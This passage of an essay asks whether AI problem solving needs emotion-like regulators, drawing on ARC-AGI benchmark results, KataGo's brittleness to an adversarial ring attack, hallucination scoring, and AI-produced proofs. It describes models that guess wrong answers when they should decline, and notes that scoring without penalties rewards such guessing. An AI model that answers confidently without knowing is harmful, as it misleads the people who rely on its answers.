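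A regulator is therefore most useful if it doesn't share the blind spots of the system it regulates. For example, a few lines of code could count the open points next to every large group and make the program search for threats when any group had fewer than five. This rule would detect the ring because it doesn't rely on anything KataGo learned. It is also simple, and Sutskever thinks simplicity makes a signal useful in many situations. But it wouldn't help with the two-stone gifts, and nobody would have known to write it before seeing the attack.

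### Search, memory and games without instructions

Search works much better when a program can check its own candidate solutions. In an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, for example, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured "before" and "after" grids and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A computer can write many small programs that might express the rule, run each on the example pairs, and discard those that give a wrong grid, so it doesn't need to know in advance which idea will work.

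*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system of this kind, built on an open Chinese language model and run without internet access. Several agents write and test programs separately, and another process inspects and revises their answers. The system scored 87.22 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry the year before scored 24 per cent on the private puzzles. Frieder attributes the system's performance to many design and training choices, not search alone.

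ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a better test of whether a system can get out of dead ends. It consists of small games without instructions, so players have to experiment to discover the rules and even the goal. People can solve all of the games, but in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, written that May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent. The analysts examined 160 replays along with the models' reasoning, and found that models abandoned correct ideas or "locked onto a wrong idea and couldn't let go". People who argue that problem solving requires emotions would expect a machine without frustration or boredom to fail in this way.

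By September, however, the problem had largely disappeared. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores of a new OpenAI model at six levels of reasoning effort, which means how much it reasons before acting:

| Reasoning effort | Score in the standard setup | Cost in the standard setup | Score with reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% |
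| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% |

More computation per problem can help because the model has time to compare several explanations and check a plan before using a move. In the standard setup, the score rose from 17.5 per cent at low effort to 62.7 per cent at maximum effort. Maximum effort also cost the least, possibly because better plans took fewer moves. But more effort didn't always help, since the model scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with a little.

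Memory made a bigger difference than effort. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other setup keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported the same effect in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the standard setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. Faisal gives similar figures for newer models: GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent in the standard setup and 100 per cent in the other, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8 and 97.5 per cent. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in the standard setup, 81.2 per cent.

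These comparisons are useful because the model stays the same. Whatever emotion-like states GPT-6 Astra has, it had them in both setups, and it still failed many games when it couldn't keep its reasoning. Better records seem to have provided much of the benefit one might have expected from frustration. As Frieder's system plays, it writes confirmed rules and ruled-out ideas into files. This resembles Simon's discouragement rule, which includes a list of methods that have already failed. The system scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 without any retraining on the test games.

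Astra succeeded without trying everything. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and found the median number of moves they needed to finish each level. When its reasoning was kept between moves, Astra at maximum effort used fewer moves than the human median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize says it had expected people to remain more efficient. Astra also wrote itself notes in an improvised shorthand that recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next.

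Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of language models, calls this ability impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* but says that nobody knows how robust it is. He expects Astra to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize doesn't claim that the result proves general intelligence. The games always respond in the same way to the same move, and each has a fixed goal. A player can therefore rely on a rule after testing it once, whereas a café owner who stays open late one evening and sells nothing can't be sure that the next late evening will go the same way. Faisal reports that the organisers plan a new test for early 2027, which will require solvers to invent new ideas as well as apply known ones.

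### Knowing when not to answer

A system in an unfamiliar situation can also avoid a mistake by declining to act. To do so, it needs calibrated uncertainty, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred answers with 70 per cent confidence in each, about seventy will be correct.

Calibration alone isn't enough, because the model also needs a reason to stay silent. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal. A model that is 10 per cent sure can expect to gain 0.1 points by guessing, so training on this test encourages guessing. If a wrong answer instead costs one point, a model that is right with probability *p* can expect

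*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

points. It should answer only if it is more than 50 per cent sure.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, use this kind of scoring. Their test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, where they work, also reports how often a model answers wrongly when it should have admitted that it didn't know:

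hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals).

Suppose one model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, answers 160 wrongly and declines the other 240. Its hallucination rate is 160 ÷ 400, or 40 per cent, and its net score is 60 − 16 = 44. A second model gets 500 right, answers 20 wrongly and declines 480. Its hallucination rate is 4 per cent and its net score is 48, which is higher than the first model's even though it got fewer questions right.

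Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* test, released in November 2025, reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. By autumn 2026, hallucination rates varied widely between models from different companies. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives a rate of 4 per cent for two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort.

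The model with the best net score, Claude Fable 5.2, guesses far more often. It answered 79 per cent of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67, so it must have answered about 12 per cent wrongly, which is more than half of the questions it didn't get right. It came first because it answered so many questions correctly. The tiny model LFM3-1.7B had a hallucination rate of only 8 per cent, so a model doesn't need much knowledge to avoid guessing when it lacks an answer.

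Robustness involves more than one ability. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, but it gave wrong answers to most of the factual questions it should have declined. People often notice that they don't know something through a feeling of doubt, and one could call a model's equivalent an emotion-like regulator. But these figures give no evidence that the cautious models feel more doubt than the others. The differences between companies could simply reflect how heavily each one penalises wrong answers in training.

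### Proofs and open-ended research

OpenAI points out that GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-open problem about networks, yet did badly at two-dimensional puzzle games before the company changed the settings. Faisal mentions two stronger results that came later, OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude.

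The proofs show that AI systems can do more than repeat familiar solutions, because nobody had solved these problems before. They also required long efforts in which most approaches must have failed. To abandon dead ends in mathematics, these systems must have either human-like emotions or something they learned that works as well.

Mathematics has an advantage that most work lacks, which is that a computer can check a finished proof. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt. If it makes 500 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

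1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 0.993.

If a model makes hundreds of attempts at a proof and one is correct, a proof checker will find it. But suppose the model writes 500 research papers, of which five are good, and the only judge is right 90 per cent of the time about both good and bad papers. The judge will accept four or five good papers and about fifty bad ones, so only one accepted paper in twelve will be good. Writing more papers doesn't improve this proportion.

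Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think most attempts to measure whether AI can automate AI research rely on verifiable tasks. In their first test, leading AI agents did open-ended research and wrote papers about it, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. They plan to repeat the test with newer models.

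This gap supports one of the better arguments that emotions are needed, because it resembles Elliot's condition. He did well on tests but couldn't manage a working day or judge a business partner. If he failed at open-ended tasks because he had lost his emotions, perhaps models fail at them because they lack something similar, such as more interest in one question than another or unease about a weak result.

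But a shortage of good training signals would produce the same pattern. A developer can reward a model a million times for proofs that pass a checker, but has no comparable way to reward it for choosing a question that other researchers will find important ten years later. If training signals are the problem, better ways of judging open-ended work should narrow the gap without anyone changing the models' emotion-like states, whereas the gap should remain if missing emotions are the problem. Kapoor and colleagues' result doesn't favour either explanation.

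### Looking for an emotion-free comparison

The AI successes of 2026 don't prove that general problem solving can do without emotion, because language models learned from human text and at least some of them have emotion vectors that affect what they do. Claude Fable 5.2 may have solved unfamiliar games without any help from these vectors, or it may have relied on them throughout, and its score doesn't show which.

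Programs that learn only by self-play offer a cleaner comparison. KataGo, for example, doesn't learn from people's writing, so it can't pick up frustration or boredom from it. It still became much better than any human at Go, which requires a player to abandon failing plans and decide where on a large board to look. But Go is only one game, with fixed rules. The ring attack shows that KataGo can be brittle, but it isn't strong evidence that a lack of emotions is the cause, because systems that have learned about emotions are brittle too. Irrelevant facts still mislead some language models, and even one as strong as Claude Fable 5.2 often guesses when it ought to decline.

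Even KataGo has something like a regulator. When its estimate for a move falls, its search spends more time on other moves, which is a kind of shift in attention. Few people would call this an emotion. If it counted as one, almost any program that compares its options would have emotions, and no program could be evidence against the claim that emotions are necessary.

Some solvers of ARC puzzles cover more varied problems without learning from human text. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe AlexNot, a program with no neural network. It searches for short rules that explain the example grids, using pattern detectors that its designers wrote by hand. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 per puzzle. Case and Danger say this score is comparable to the top three private scores of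 2025. Combined with the 2025 winner's neural network, AlexNot reached 31.53 per cent on the competition leaderboard. Critics can inspect every step of its reasoning to check that it contains nothing like an emotion.

In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small neural network from scratch only on puzzles. It solved 44 per cent of the original, easier ARC puzzles and 7 per cent of those in ARC-AGI-2. Faisal mentions a 76-million-parameter model, also trained from scratch, that scored 35.69 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. These results show that a system can solve some new kinds of problems with no emotional material in its training, at least where the training consisted only of puzzles.

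They are still far below the 95.8 per cent that ARC Prize lists for GPT-6.2 Astra. Large models have vastly more computing power and have read about geometry, programming and games. This seems much more relevant to puzzles with coloured grids than what they learn from people's writing about feelings, which a defender of emotion could credit for the difference.

A fair comparison would need two models of the same size with the same knowledge, only one of which had learned about emotions. The model that hadn't would be very hard to train, because emotion appears in novels, court records, medical advice and even programmers' comments on their own code. Removing all of this would also remove most of what the model could learn about why people do things. If it then did worse at running a shop, we couldn't tell whether this was because it lacked emotions or because it knew too little about customers.

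It is more practical to start with a capable model and weaken some of its emotion vectors while it plays unfamiliar games. Researchers could weaken vectors such as "frustrated" and "bored" in one group of runs, weaken random directions by the same amount in a second group, and leave a third group alone. They could then count the moves in each game that rely on a rule the game has already contradicted. If the first group made more of these moves than the other two, the model would have been using the weakened vectors to let go of bad ideas. The researchers would still have to test whether a written list of ruled-out ideas could serve the same purpose.
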